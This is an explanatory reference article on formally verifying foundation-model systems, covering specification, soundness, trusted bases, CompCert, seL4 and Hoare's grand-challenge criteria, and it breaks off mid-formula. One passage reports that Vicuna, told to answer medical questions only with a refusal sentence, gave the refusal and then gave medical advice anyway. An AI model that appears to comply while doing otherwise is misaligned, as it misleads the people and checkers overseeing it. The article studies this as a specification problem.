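# Formal verification of systems built on foundation models in constrained domains

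## What does it mean to formally verify a system built on a foundation model?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Engineers routinely verify computer chips this way, and researchers have verified a compiler and the core of an operating system. This reference is about whether formal verification could also work for products that contain a foundation model, which is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term. One of its examples, the language model GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such models learn largely from unlabelled data by predicting missing parts of it (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal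 Alignment*, 2025). Developers can therefore train one without writing down what a correct output is, which makes it harder to prove anything about the model later, because a proof needs a specification.

Users usually interact with a foundation-model-based system, which consists of the model and the prompts, tools, checkers, controllers and hardware around it. A proof about the model is not by itself a proof about the system, and much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating the two.

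*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), a report on a four-day research seminar in Japan, records the long-term aim of verifying a foundation model "within a constrained and formally specified domain". A constrained domain is a task for which someone has formally specified the admissible inputs, acceptable outputs and operating conditions, which excludes open conversation.

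Suppose an operator tells a delivery drone in a small town, "Take this to the clinic on Mill Road and stay away from the school." Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model turns the text into a command (destination, route, altitude, speed), and an autopilot carries it out. The admissible inputs are requests for delivery to one of 300 points on a map. An acceptable command has a listed destination, an altitude below 100 metres and a route outside the no-fly zones. The operating conditions include the map, a wind limit and a minimum battery charge.

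### From request to command

Most language models are transformers, a network design that processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it looks up in a learned table. Tokens are discrete, but their embeddings are points in a continuous space, and infinitely many points between the embeddings for "clinic" and "school" don't correspond to any token. A proof that covers a region of that space may therefore cover many inputs that no text could produce.

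Attention then mixes information between positions. From the vector at each position *i* the network computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, which are three further vectors. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₗ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over the current position and the earlier ones. The result at position *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. When the model is about to write the destination, "clinic" may carry a large weight. What matters for later proofs is that queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the network multiplies uncertain quantities by one another and passes them through an exponential. A typical model repeats this over dozens of layers, with simpler layers in between.

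The last layer gives each token *v* in the vocabulary a score *z*ᵥ, and the probability of that token is exp(*z*ᵥ/*T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/*T*), where *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads across tokens. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A command of forty tokens takes forty runs, each depending on the draws before it.

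*The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2024) lists this randomness among the obstacles to verifying language models, along with the size of the input space and the lack of formal specifications. Randomness is perhaps the most manageable of these. The network is a fixed function from tokens to probabilities, and randomness enters only when the next token is drawn. Always choosing the most probable token removes it, apart from small numerical differences between machines. With plain sampling, though, the formula above gives every token a probability greater than zero, so every string of tokens is possible and the claim "this model never emits a forbidden command" is false, however well the model is trained. An engineer then has to restrict which tokens can be drawn, accept a bound on the probability of the command, or block the command downstream.

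### Why testing does not settle the matter

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and a constrained domain excludes them. If the drone's operators had to choose among 40 fixed sentence patterns and 300 destinations, there would be 12,000 possible requests. With the random draw switched off, a computer could run them all, and this exhaustive test would be a proof.

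Exhaustive testing becomes infeasible again when the inputs are slightly less constrained. Suppose each request is ten tokens long and the speech recogniser may get any two of them wrong. Each request then has about 10¹¹ variants, and the whole domain has about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, which would take 43,000 years to test at a thousand requests a second. A practical test suite therefore samples from the domain. Ten thousand successes are good evidence that failures are rare among requests like those in the sample, but they don't rule out that some particular mishearing sends the drone to the school. The project behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, makes the usual distinction that testing can only show the presence of bugs, while verification can prove their absence.

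A proof avoids the counting problem because it covers whole sets of inputs at once. If a line of code replaces the requested altitude *h* with the smaller of *h* and 100, we know without testing any values of *h* that the result never exceeds 100. The corresponding technique for neural networks is bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's values layer by layer.

### What a verifier's answer means

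A specification consists of a precondition, which defines a set *X* of inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the set *Y* of allowed outputs. Verifying a network *f* means proving that *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

The best-known example is adversarial robustness, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines for a classifier as giving the same class to every input within a distance ε of a given input *c*. This definition is precise, but it doesn't require the class to be correct. A network that misclassifies *c* can still be proved robust if it gives every input within ε the same class as *c*.

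A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an admissible input with an unacceptable output), or no answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that never returns an answer is also sound.

The field's annual competition penalises a wrong verdict much more heavily than a failure to reach one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong verdict. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected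 score only if the guess has better than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. But the organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports "proved" can therefore escape the penalty if no other tool finds a counterexample, so a record without penalties is evidence that a tool is sound but does not prove it.

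### What a proof leaves assumed

Even a correct proof by a sound verifier depends on three things outside it: the specification, the model of the environment and the trusted base. If the drone's specification omits a new playground from the no-fly zones, the drone can satisfy the specification and still fly over the playground. The model of the environment describes the wind, sensors and surroundings that the proof assumes. If a crane went up last week and is not on the map, the proof does not cover it. The trusted base consists of the parts of the system and its tools that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

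A verified system can still depend on a small trusted base, the parts that are assumed to work correctly without proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one processor family, about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code, and the hardware. The project regards this list as a strength because a reviewer can concentrate on a few items instead of the whole kernel. It also concedes that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate them by means other than proof.

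The April 2026 kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows where a verified program can still fail. Lean is a programming language in which one can also write machine-checked proofs. The program was lean-zip, a version of a widely used compression library, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file of under a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger had an AI agent test it with malformed inputs in about 105 million runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which the specification did not cover. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made this code run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every compiled Lean program, which is part of the trusted base. An addition there could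 wrap around to a tiny number, so that the program reserved far too little memory.

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An honest mathematician would be unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but it is more worrying when the proofs come from an untrusted source.

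Many algorithms for verifying neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round numbers, and their results can depend on the order in which a machine performs its additions. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the deployed one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks whose deployed behaviour differs from that of the full-precision version in a way that causes wrong results from every sound verifier its authors knew of.

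### Three claims about one drone

Calling a system like the drone "verified" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

They could mean that the model's weights satisfy a property for all inputs in a set. For the drone, the property would be that for every request *x* in *X*, including those with two misheard tokens, the command *f*(*x*) names the destination that the operator asked for. This is the only one of the three claims that covers whether the model interprets requests correctly in general. A proof of it applies to one set of weights, one system prompt and one kind of arithmetic, so it no longer holds if the supplier retrains the model.

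Formal verification can also mean that a checker has examined one particular output. For example, a short program reads a flight command, looks up the destination on the map, and tests the altitude and the route. If the command passes these tests, it is acceptable, but the result doesn't apply to the next command. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can be large and opaque because trust rests on the specification and the checker rather than on the generator. For some tasks, the model can supply a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can check. This approach is limited by the information available to the checker. If the operator asked for Mill Road and the model wrote Mill Lane, the command can still pass because both are on the map.

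The remaining claim is that the complete system stays safe whatever the model outputs. Formally, for every sequence of commands *u* and every disturbance *w* within the stated limits, the drone remains in a safe set of states *S*. The model's weights do not appear in this statement, so it must hold even if the model produces nonsense or an attacker has replaced it. Engineers try to achieve this through runtime assurance, in which a monitor restricts or replaces the controller when safety conditions are about to fail. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, in that the learned controller proposes actions but has only conditional power to carry them out. Safety in this sense does not guarantee usefulness, since a drone that never leaves its pad satisfies the specification.

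Proving one of these claims can sometimes support another. If the system checks every command and discards those that fail, and someone proves that no command can reach the autopilot by another path, then the output checks become part of an argument about the whole system. A proof about the weights is not enough for such an argument, because wind can push a drone into a no-fly zone even when its command is correct.

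### Verifying a model and verifying with one

A separate line of work uses foundation models to help verify other software. Zhang, Cai and colleagues distinguish "FMs for LLMs" from "LLMs for FMs", where FM stands for formal methods and LLM for large language model. The Shonan seminar's report instead uses FM to mean foundation model.

The lean-zip case belongs to this second line of work. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs, but the theorem is about compression and would still be true if the agents were unreliable at everything else. The proof checker cannot show that the formal statement matches what somebody wanted. Zhang, Cai and colleagues give an example in which a language model translates a scheduling problem into logical constraints for an automated solver. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first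 attempt left out the days on which each person is not free. Under those constraints, a sound solver could return Monday as a valid answer, even though Emma and Alex are both busy that day.

A language model might well write the drone's route checker, along with a proof that the checker never accepts a path through a no-fly zone. If an independent program confirms the proof, and the people responsible have read the statement it proves, they have good reason to rely on the checker. They would still have no theorem about the language model that processes the operator's instructions.

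## Why is this called a grand challenge?

The phrase comes from Shonan Meeting 235, a seminar held from 9 to 12 March 2026. Its subject was cyber-physical systems, such as cars and drones, in which software controls a machine and some of that software is produced by training. The organisers were Xi Zheng of Macquarie University, Sanjoy Baruah of Washington University in St. Louis and Simon Thompson of the Japanese company TIER IV. Thompson was the only one of the 23 listed participants from a company, and the others came from universities in the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan.

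Most of the seminar was about using foundation models to test and verify other systems. Verifying the models themselves was one topic among several, and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University proposed it as a grand challenge in a half-hour talk. By the last day, the participants had settled on four problems, which Zheng and colleagues describe in the seminar's report as a hierarchy of grand challenges comparable to earlier work on verified compilers and kernels.

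One goal is verified code translation, in which a language model rewrites a program in another programming language and a proof shows that the new program behaves like the old one. Another is a verified planner, in which a language model proposes actions for a machine and the plans provably respect the machine's constraints. The participants also want to check scientific foundation models against physical invariants, quantities that physics holds fixed. For example, a model of flow through a closed network of pipes should not predict an increase in the total amount of water. The most distant goal is to verify a foundation model within a formally specified domain, such as the drone's delivery requests.

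The seminar's report also uses "grand challenge" for something much larger, the full semantic verification of general-purpose models. In a follow-up paper by fourteen of the participants, Zheng and colleagues apply the phrase to unrestricted general-purpose behaviour and add that trustworthy deployment should not have to wait for it. That target is very different from verification in a constrained domain, because a proof about unrestricted behaviour would need a specification of correct conversation on any subject. The constrained-domain version is the one worth testing against the precedents.

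### Hoare's verifying compiler

"Grand challenge" has a fairly precise meaning in this field because of Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. In *The Verifying Compiler* (January 2003), he defined it as a goal that a large part of a research community commits to, and that the community considers valuable and achievable by teamwork within a predicted time. He had in mind up to a thousand person-years of work over ten years or more.

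Hoare's example was a verifying compiler. An ordinary compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor. A verifying compiler would also check each program against assertions, which are statements such as "this index never exceeds the length of the list", and guarantee before the program ran that they held. Hoare would count the project a success once the tool was standard in a widely used programming toolset and researchers had tried it on millions of lines of open-source code and removed thousands of errors.

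A verifying compiler proves properties of the programs it compiles, and Hoare wrote that nobody would have to verify the compiler itself. A verified compiler is one that has itself been proved correct. The Shonan participants compared their problems to verified compilers, so their precedent is not really the verifying compiler that Hoare proposed.

In his list of grand challenges, Hoare classed the verifying compiler as abandoned in the 1970s, automatic translation from Russian to English as a failure of the 1960s, and a Go program of professional standard as too difficult for now. Neural networks now translate Russian and play Go, but nobody has proved that they do either correctly. Two years later, in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) gave the community fifteen years, until 2020, to finish the compiler. A British programme, *GC6*, set out to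 build it and collect real examples to try it on.

### What CompCert and seL4 proved

CompCert is the best-known verified compiler, and seL4 is the best-known verified kernel. Specialists wrote each proof largely by hand for a single program, and a computer checked it.

CompCert's first version translated a large subset of the C language into assembly code for PowerPC processors. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the theorem. For every source program *S*, compiled program *C* and behaviour *B* that does not involve an undefined operation,

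if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*.

Here Comp is the compiler, OK means it produced code rather than an error message, and ⇓ means "runs with the observable behaviour". A behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it terminates. The theorem means that if the source program is free of undefined operations, the compiled program behaves as the source program specifies. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem applies only when the compiler produces code.

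The development consists of 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and took about three person-years. Roughly 5,900 of those lines are the compiler's algorithms, 4,200 define the languages involved, and 32,000 are proof. Leroy lists what users still have to trust: the formal definitions of the source and target languages; the unverified parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turned the Coq code into a running program; and Coq itself. The verified compiler was also practical. On a small set of test programs, its compiled code ran on average 12% slower than code from GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's second optimisation level.

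Another group, Yang, Chen and colleagues, later spent three years testing C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs. Their paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), reports more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and silently produced wrong code on some, so some version of CompCert must have failed too, presumably in a part without a proof. But their passage on CompCert, quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that it had none of the errors they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong code from the development version. This is good evidence that the proof worked, because the testers were looking for failures.

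seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification, which means that everything the code can do is something the specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, provided the assumptions hold. In 2009 these were that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later describe a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

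The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the original proof covered 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. The proof is 200,000 lines long, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. It took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. Counting any defects that the proof missed would require a bug hunt like the one Yang and colleagues ran on compilers.

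### Where the comparison holds

Past verification goals have taken decades to reach. The first compiler proof, in 1967, covered only arithmetic expressions and came some forty years before CompCert. In the late 1970s a team at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to verify a secure version of Unix, and after five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. Working toward a shared target also produced tools that later projects could use. About nine of the 20 person-years spent on seL4 went into languages, libraries and proof automation, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only six person-years.

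Both projects also succeeded by narrowing the problem, as the Shonan proposal would. CompCert at first left out some features of C, including the "goto" statement, but according to the project's site it now handles almost all of the 2011 C standard and four families of processor. seL4's proof covered a single processor core, and its programmers avoided C features that made proofs awkward.

The comparison fits code translation best, because a program that translates between programming languages is a compiler. CompCert's theorem could serve as the specification almost unchanged. Leroy also explains that a translator too complicated to verify can be paired with a second program, the validator, which compares each source program with its translation and rejects the translation unless it can confirm that the two are equivalent. With a proof that the validator is correct, the pair gives as strong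 a guarantee as a verified compiler. CompCert uses this method to assign values to processor registers, because the algorithm is hard to prove correct but its answers are easy to check.

A language model could replace the unverified translator. But no validator can identify every pair of equivalent programs, so the validator would sometimes reject correct translations. The Shonan participants seem to have recognised this difficulty, because they listed code translation among the near-term targets and semantic program equivalence among the harder problems.

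### Where it breaks down

The comparison is much weaker for a foundation model in a specified domain. C already had a written standard, and CompCert's developers needed only 1,100 lines of Coq to define the subset they proved their compiler against. That definition serves for every program written in the subset. A neural network's weights also define an exact mathematical function, but they don't specify what the network should compute. The drone's operators could write down what they want for 300 destinations, but they would have to start again for a different task. In a one-page abstract of his proposal, Hoare expected the costs and benefits of formalising correctness to be the only limit on a verifying compiler's use, and that limit is much tighter for foundation models.

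The developers of seL4 could change the kernel when a proof became difficult. They kept interrupts mostly switched off so that other code could not run halfway through an update, and they moved nearly all device drivers out of the kernel. During the C verification, they made 54 changes to the code purely to help the proof. The CompCert compiler has eight intermediate languages partly because small steps are easier to verify. The developers of a neural network can choose an architecture that suits verification, but they can't rewrite a step that is hard to verify, because training sets the weights together and nobody assigned a purpose to any of them.

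To verify the seL4 kernel, Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One is that any reference to a thread's record actually points to such a record. Proving the invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of the two proof stages. The kernel had these regularities because its programmers designed it around them. In a trained network, someone would first have to discover any invariants, and there may be none that are both useful and short enough to write down.

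The software that runs the network is ordinary code, so it could be verified the way Klein and colleagues verified seL4. A proof could show that the software performs the multiplications the architecture specifies, but it would not establish whether the weights are right.

Updates are another problem, because a changed system has to be re-verified. Small, local changes to seL4 took little effort to re-verify, but one change that involved less than 5% of the code and affected parts throughout the design took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Retraining a network can change every weight, so re-verifying it is likely to take a lot of effort.

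### Hoare's criteria, one by one

Hoare gave seventeen criteria and did not expect any challenge to satisfy them all. For the constrained-domain proposal, the results are mixed.

| Criterion | What Hoare asked for | Does the proposal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Curiosity about the foundations or limits of a discipline | Yes. It asks how far proof can reach into behaviour that nobody programmed. |
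| Astonishing | Room to build something nobody had imagined | Yes. Few users of a chatbot would expect a theorem about one. |
| Testable | A clear measure of success or failure | No. It names no model, domain or property. |
| Revolutionary | A break with existing practice | Partly. Proof would replace sampling, but only for narrow tasks. |
| Research-directed | A goal that commercial development alone would not reach | Yes. Better products do not require proofs. |
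| Inspiring | Enthusiasm from almost the whole research community | No. The evidence of support is one seminar. |
| Understandable | A goal that the public can grasp | Yes. "The drone never goes to the wrong address" is easy to follow. |
| Challenging | A need for methods that do not yet exist | Yes. The participants agreed that full verification of realistic learned systems is out of reach. |
| Useful | Benefits even if the project fails | Yes. Better specifications and checkers have other uses. |
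| International | Participation from many countries | Yes. The participants worked in six countries. |
| Historical | A long-standing problem | No. Program verification is old, but this version dates from 2026. |
| Feasible | An understanding of past failures and a way to overcome them | Not shown. |
| Incremental | Intermediate goals | Yes. The participants proposed a staged agenda. |
| Co-operative | Planned work among identified teams | Partly. They agreed on joint papers and funding proposals, with no division of the work. |
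| Competitive | Clear rules for who is winning | Partly. A competition exists for verifying neural networks, but not for this goal. |
| Effective | A change in what researchers do | Too early to say. |
| Risk-managed | Known risks and strategies to meet them | Partly. The participants identified the obstacles, but most of the remedies are still research topics. |

The lack of a test for success is a serious problem, but it can be fixed. A team could currently claim success on the drone's 12,000 fixed requests, which a computer can check one by one. A usable version of the challenge would specify the weights, the inputs and the property in advance, with too many inputs to test exhaustively.

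Feasibility is a harder problem. Hoare could point to eight changes since the early attempts, among them faster machines, much better solvers for logical formulas, and a large stock of open-source code to practise on. The one comparable change now is that AI agents can write machine-checked proofs, as they did for lean-zip, which reduces the labour that dominated the work on CompCert and seL4. It is less clear how much they help with a trained network, where the obstacle is working out what to prove and which regularities a proof could use, before anyone can write the proof.

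Hoare thought that many of the long-term research problems collected by the computer scientist Jim Gray fully met the criteria of ambition but not yet those of maturity and feasibility, so he did not call them grand challenges. By the same standard, verifying a foundation model in a specified domain is still a long-range research goal. Code translation better qualifies as a grand challenge because it has a ready-made specification and a known way to check the answers.

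## Which tasks can be specified precisely enough to verify?

People usually train a neural network because they can't write down the rule it should follow. Nobody has a formula that separates photographs of pedestrians from photographs of lampposts, so developers train the network on labelled examples instead. The labels are a partial specification because they give the right answer only for the photographs in the collection, while a proof needs a statement that covers every photograph the camera might take.

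*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that a good specification would cover exactly the inputs the network will meet in use, which researchers call the data manifold. In most cases nobody can define that set mathematically, so researchers usually settle for robustness in a small region around each training example. Robustness refers only to distances between inputs, so they can specify it without having to define objects such as pedestrians.

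Finding a proof is a computation, so faster machines and better algorithms help, and a checker can confirm the result. A specification has to match what people want, which has no formal version to check it against. Engineers notice when a proof fails, but a proof based on a wrong specification may well succeed, and they don't notice the error until the system misbehaves.

Specifying the behaviour of the whole machine instead of the network sometimes helps. "The car stays at least two metres from every object" is easy to write in terms of positions and speeds, even though "the camera recognises pedestrians" is not. But verifying the distance requirement still involves relating the camera's output to the true positions, and that relation is hard to specify for the same reason.

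### What can be stated for six kinds of task

| Task | Sample specification | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Code | For every list of integers, the program returns the same integers in ascending order. | Running time, memory use, and whether the user needed a sorted list |
| Mathematics | For every natural number *n*, there is a prime greater than *n*. | Whether the formal definitions match the ones mathematicians use |
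| Control | At every moment, the drone is outside the school's no-fly zone. | Whether the drone ever arrives |
| Physical prediction | The predicted volume of water in a closed network of pipes never changes. | Whether the water is in the right pipes |
| Text classification | Every point in a given box gets the label "asks whether this is a machine". | Which sentences, if any, the points correspond to |
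| Open conversation | Every reply to a medical question contains a fixed refusal sentence. | What else the reply contains |

Code is the easiest of these to specify, because programs already have an exact meaning, but a specification can be much weaker than it looks. For example, a sorting function might be specified by the type "takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers". This is easy to check, but a function that always returns the empty list also has that type. Requiring the output to be in ascending order doesn't exclude this function, since an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same integers as the input, each the same number of times. For code translation, the old program can serve as the specification, but the new program must then reproduce its bugs.

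In mathematics, the specification is the theorem statement together with the definitions it uses. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, because every operation has to return a value. Someone who forgets this can write a conjecture that uses subtraction and prove an easier statement than the one they intended.

Control engineers routinely write specifications, either as a set of safe states or in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, uses this kind of specification. Its network takes five measurements of an aircraft and an approaching intruder, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. The system's designers wrote nine properties for it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, one of them is that the network never advises "clear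 of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. This property is exact, because "directly ahead" is defined as an interval of angles, but it is weak, because it permits any of the four turns, including the wrong one.

Conservation laws are attractive specifications because they come from physics, so nobody has to agree on what users want. They rule out some wrong answers but don't determine the right one, since a model that predicts that water never moves still conserves the water.

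The content of a reply in open conversation is very hard to specify, although its form is easy to specify. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) told Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, to answer any medical question only with a sentence saying that it was not authorised to give medical advice. Some of its replies contained that sentence and then gave explicit medical advice. A checker that looked for the refusal would have passed them. A stricter specification could require the refusal and nothing else, but someone would still have to define which questions are medical.

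In a talk summarised by Zheng and colleagues, Ruzica Piskac of Yale University argued that legal, policy and ethical considerations often make it difficult to formalise properties ahead of time. She proposed investigating decisions afterwards instead. Her tool, SOID, uses a logical solver to work out what a system would have done with different inputs, for example whether a self-driving car would still have accelerated if another car's signal had been different. This can help assign responsibility after an accident, but not prevent it.

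### Putting a sentence in a box

Text classification is the most instructive of the six, because researchers have written formal specifications for it and measured how well they fit. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) built ANTONIO, a tool that turns language datasets into verification problems, hoping to bring such problems into verification competitions. Ladner and colleagues now list one, safeNLP, among the 2026 benchmarks.

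Some laws and proposed laws would require a chatbot to admit that it is a machine when a user asks. To help the chatbot comply, a small classifier could read each message first and flag those in which the user asks this. The dataset for this task, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 messages, and the researchers labelled half of them as ones to flag. A second dataset has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries, and the classifier has to flag the medical ones.

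The construction starts from one message, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" A program makes six variants of it by dropping a word, repeating a word, changing the tense and so on. Then a pretrained language model, S-BERT, embeds all seven sentences, so that each one reaches the classifier as a list of 30 numbers. Write *E*(*s*) for the list that belongs to sentence *s*. The box *B* around the seven sentences is the set of all points *x* for which

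minᵢ *E*(*s*ᵢ)ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ maxᵢ *E*(*s*ᵢ)ⱼ for every coordinate *j* from 1 to 30.

The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the label "flag" to every point in *B*. Casadio and colleagues chose boxes because every verifier supports them. The smallest convex shape around the points would fit more closely, but finding it in this many dimensions takes too much computation. They also rotate the coordinate axes to line up with the data, which makes the boxes smaller.

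The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters. The proof covers none of S-BERT's 22 million parameters. The theorem about the classifier therefore remains true but stops being useful if S-BERT puts a sentence in an odd position in the embedding space.

Cordeiro and colleagues split a proof about a program that contains a network into three lemmas. The first is that the network *f* has some numerical property Ξ. The second is that any network with property Ξ, once combined with the code that turns real objects into numbers and back, has a property Φ that concerns the objects themselves. The third is that any component with property Φ makes the whole program meet its requirement Ψ. A neural network verifier proves only the first lemma. The embedding gap, a mismatch between regions of numbers and the objects they are supposed to represent,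 appears in the step from Ξ to Φ.

One simple example is an input that can only be Yes or No, encoded as 1 and 0. Verifiers usually treat it as any number from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that represent neither answer. A proof for the whole interval is valid because it covers both 0 and 1, but the verifier may fail to find one because of a value that never occurs. When the inputs are sentences, the range of values being checked also leaves out inputs that do occur.

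### What the box contains and what it misses

Seven points span at most six dimensions, whereas the box extends through all 30 and has about a billion corners. Most of the box is not near any sentence, so a verifier can reject a classifier for a mistake at a point that no user could reach by typing.

Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variants of the messages to be flagged, with typing errors and altered words, and counted how many fell inside at least one box. They then tried to prove the property for each box with ERAN, a verifier that uses bound propagation.

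| Region | Variants inside | Regions proved |
|---|---|---|
| A cube around each message, extending 0.005 each way | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| A cube around each message, extending 0.05 each way | 38.47% | 0% |
| A box around each message and its word-level variants | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| One box around all the messages, trimmed to exclude the others | 50.91% | 0% |

On the medical data, the smallest cubes had a proof rate of 88.67% but contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. A reader who saw only the proof rate would think the verification had gone well, so the researchers want such papers to report both numbers. The boxes built from variants have a higher proof rate and contain more variants than the larger cubes, despite having nearly the same volume, so shape matters as well as size.

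Better tools and training raise the proof rate substantially. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the word-level boxes, and 45.12% after the researchers trained the classifier on the worst points they could find inside such boxes. In the best result on the medical data, another verifier proved 88.41% of the boxes, and the boxes as a whole contained 28.74% of the variants.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. The 47.67% counts variants in every box, including boxes that no verifier proved. If the variants were spread evenly, only about a fifth of them would lie in a box that Marabou had proved. The variants are also misspelt or scrambled copies of messages already in the dataset, and the rules that produced them resemble the rules that built the boxes. A message that asked the same thing in quite different words could easily fall outside the boxes. However,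 the boxes contain nearly half of the variants while filling less than 10⁻²² percent of the region that the training sentences span, which shows that S-BERT does place similar sentences close together.

A box can also contain a sentence that should be classified differently. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is a machine. If that sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting the share of boxes that contain such a sentence, which they call the embedding error.

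A classifier that flagged every message would pass all of these proofs, because the boxes surround only messages that it should flag. The other messages in the dataset have no common meaning to draw a box around. Training on the boxes pushes classifiers partway toward flagging everything. With the largest of the three embedding models tested, it raised the share of identity questions caught from 87% to 99.8%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 97% to 60%. The researchers argue that a safety filter can tolerate false alarms. That seems reasonable for a rare warning, but less so when four flags in ten are wrong.

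### What counts as the same meaning?

The boxes depend on the assumption that the variants keep the meaning of the original. Casadio and colleagues tested this by asking two people to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For the R-U-A-Robot messages that Vicuna had rephrased, one judge thought the label was still correct in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. They also disagreed about which labels were still correct. Over all the pairs, their agreement on labels was 0.29, on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement.

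One message ended "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and its variant ended "does that make it a machine or a person". Both judges found the meanings similar but thought the label had changed, because the variant is no longer about the chatbot. The medical variants had other problems. For example, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

Automatic measures of whether two questions mean the same thing can disagree. The researchers also filtered the variants by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. At the same threshold, the filter kept 67% of the rephrased identity questions with one embedding model and 82% with another. An engineer who used this filter to define "same meaning" would get a different specification from each model.

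Tokenization makes text hard to specify even before meaning is considered. A tokenizer might store "robot" as a single token but split "ronot" into two or three, so one typo can change the number of tokens and shift everything after it. If the network reads the text token by token, the two inputs have different lengths, and no box around the first can contain the second, however wide it is. Some researchers avoid this problem by considering only swaps of one word for another in the same position. Embedding the whole sentence as a fixed-length vector also avoids it, but leaves the tokenizer unverified. Two strings can also look identical on a screen but consist of different characters. A specification for text therefore has to define which strings it covers, which a description like "every way of asking this question" fails to do.

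### Translating requirements into logic

Even for control, where the target language is formal, the requirement usually starts as a sentence. Suppose the drone's operators write, "If the battery falls below 20%, the drone returns to base." One translation into temporal logic is

G(*b* < 20 → F *h*),

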